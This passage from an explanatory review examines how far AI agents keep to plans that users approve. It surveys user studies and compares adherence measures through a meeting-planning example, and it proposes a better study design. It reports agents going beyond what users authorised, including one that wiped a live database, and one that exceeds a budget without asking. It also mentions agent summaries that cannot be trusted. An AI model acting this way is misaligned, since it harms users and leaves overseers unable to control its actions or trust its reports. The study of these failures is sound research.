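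The researchers then surveyed 73 people who regularly delegate work to agents. Each person read about five categories of failure, each with a short scenario, and said whether they had experienced it, how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category, so the results for any one category are rough.

Only 36 of the 73 survey respondents described a specific failure when asked at the start to recall one without prompting. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories, but after respondents read the scenarios, each category was familiar to at least one of them from experience. How often people reported a category on Reddit was also unrelated to how many respondents had experienced it. Complaints are therefore useful for discovering kinds of failure, but they are a poor measure of how common each kind is.

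Across the categories, people tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. Someone who approves a plan and waits for signs of trouble may therefore miss the most serious departures from it. One participant had learned to inspect the agent's changes instead of trusting its summary of them.

A good result doesn't always satisfy the user either. Mittal and colleagues cite *Assistant or Actor?*, a 2026 study of "delegation regret" by Pochampally, An and Chen, in which students used a general-purpose agent. Users often regretted delegating when the agent went beyond what they had meant to authorise, even if they rated the final output a success. A user might feel the same regret about a meeting in Geneva that went very well if the agent had exceeded what they meant to authorise.

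### How far the results apply to newer models

The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in the controlled experiments. Liu and colleagues used models from 2025, one of them a reduced version of a larger model. Oota and colleagues used small or fast open-weight models from 2026. Voria and colleagues compared commercial products, whose underlying models can change over time. The users in Mittal and colleagues' study used many different agents.

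Newer models will probably make fewer simple errors, such as DeepSeek-R1's malformed commands. It is harder to predict whether they will keep to their plans more closely. GPT-5 mini skipped a planned phase most often when a bug was easy, and more bugs are easy for a stronger model. A stronger model may also be better at noticing when a planned step is pointless. It could therefore depart from its plans more often and with better reason, which would lower its adherence score.

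### Can these measures recognise a refinement?

Suppose the user approves a three-step plan for the Lyon meeting: choose the days, rent a hall and buy train tickets. The table applies two of the measures to four ways of carrying it out. Liu and colleagues designed their score for coding, so this example only illustrates how the formula works.

| What the assistant does | Score of Liu and colleagues | Order check of Oota and colleagues | Within the approved plan? |
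|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the user's calendar, then takes the three steps | 0.91 | Passes | Yes |
| Buys the tickets before renting the hall | 0.87 | Fails | Yes, if the user didn't care about the order |
| Takes the three steps but rents a hall in Lisbon | 1.00 | Fails | No |
| Takes the three steps, then moves the user's board meeting | 0.91 | Passes | No |

The formula penalises any new kind of work, so it deducts as much for the helpful calendar check as for interfering with the board meeting. It gives full marks for renting the hall in Lisbon, because renting a hall is the right kind of step wherever the hall is. The order check handles the Lisbon case better because it also compares the object of each action with the plan, but it ignores extra actions, however harmful.

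In one scenario from Mittal and colleagues' survey, based on real reports, a user asked an agent to stop an app from creating two kinds of notification. The agent proposed to change a function, deploy the change and add a tool that the user could run later to delete old notifications. It then wiped the whole live database. If it had also taken the three planned steps in order, it would have passed the order check. The wipe would have counted as one extra kind of action, giving the agent a score of 0.91 on the formula, the same as the coding agent that tried to reproduce a bug before reading the code.

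Voria and colleagues' method comes closest to testing what a plan states, because it checks each term separately against the result. It could detect a hall in Lisbon or a total above 10,000 euros. It wouldn't detect a lecture theatre unsuitable for group work, or a date that clashes with the board meeting, because the plan doesn't mention group work or the board meeting. Users' reports capture such problems only when the user notices them and complains.

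None of these measures can reliably distinguish an acceptable refinement of a plan from a departure from it. That distinction depends on the approver's purposes and other plans as well as on the plan's text, and none of the studies recorded those purposes and other plans before the agent began work.

### A study that could tell them apart

In a better study, people would approve plans for tasks they care about. Before the agent starts, each person would record which terms are fixed, which choices are open, what each step is for and what else they have planned. The agent would see only what an assistant normally sees. The researchers could then compare its choices with a record that nobody had adjusted to fit the outcome.

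They would also need to vary the plan, as Liu and colleagues did. Half the users could approve Lyon and the other half Lille, to test whether the approval changes what the agent does.

Most runs would test the agent's judgement. In some, the plan would leave open a choice between several suitable halls, and the agent should simply choose one. In others, a cheaper flight or a better venue in Geneva would give the agent a reason to break a term of the plan, or every hall would turn out to cost more than the limit. For each decision, the researchers would record whether the agent filled a gap acceptably, filled it in a way that defeated the user's purpose, asked before changing a term, or changed it without asking.

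Suppose that in 100 runs no hall costs less than 6,000 euros. One agent always stops and asks the user. Another always rents a hall for 6,300 euros and then buys the tickets. The second agent gets a perfect score for adherence because it completes every planned step in order, while the first leaves two of its three steps undone until the user answers. The first agent would rank higher in a study that recorded whether the agents asked the user.

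The approvers should judge the agent's choices without knowing which system made them, and at least two other people should judge the same choices independently. Oota and colleagues' raters saw only the plan and the actions, and they agreed only weakly about whether agents had followed the plan. If raters who also know the user's purposes agree much more often, the weak agreement was mainly due to the missing information. If they still disagree, some plans may be too vague for anyone to say whether an agent has followed them.
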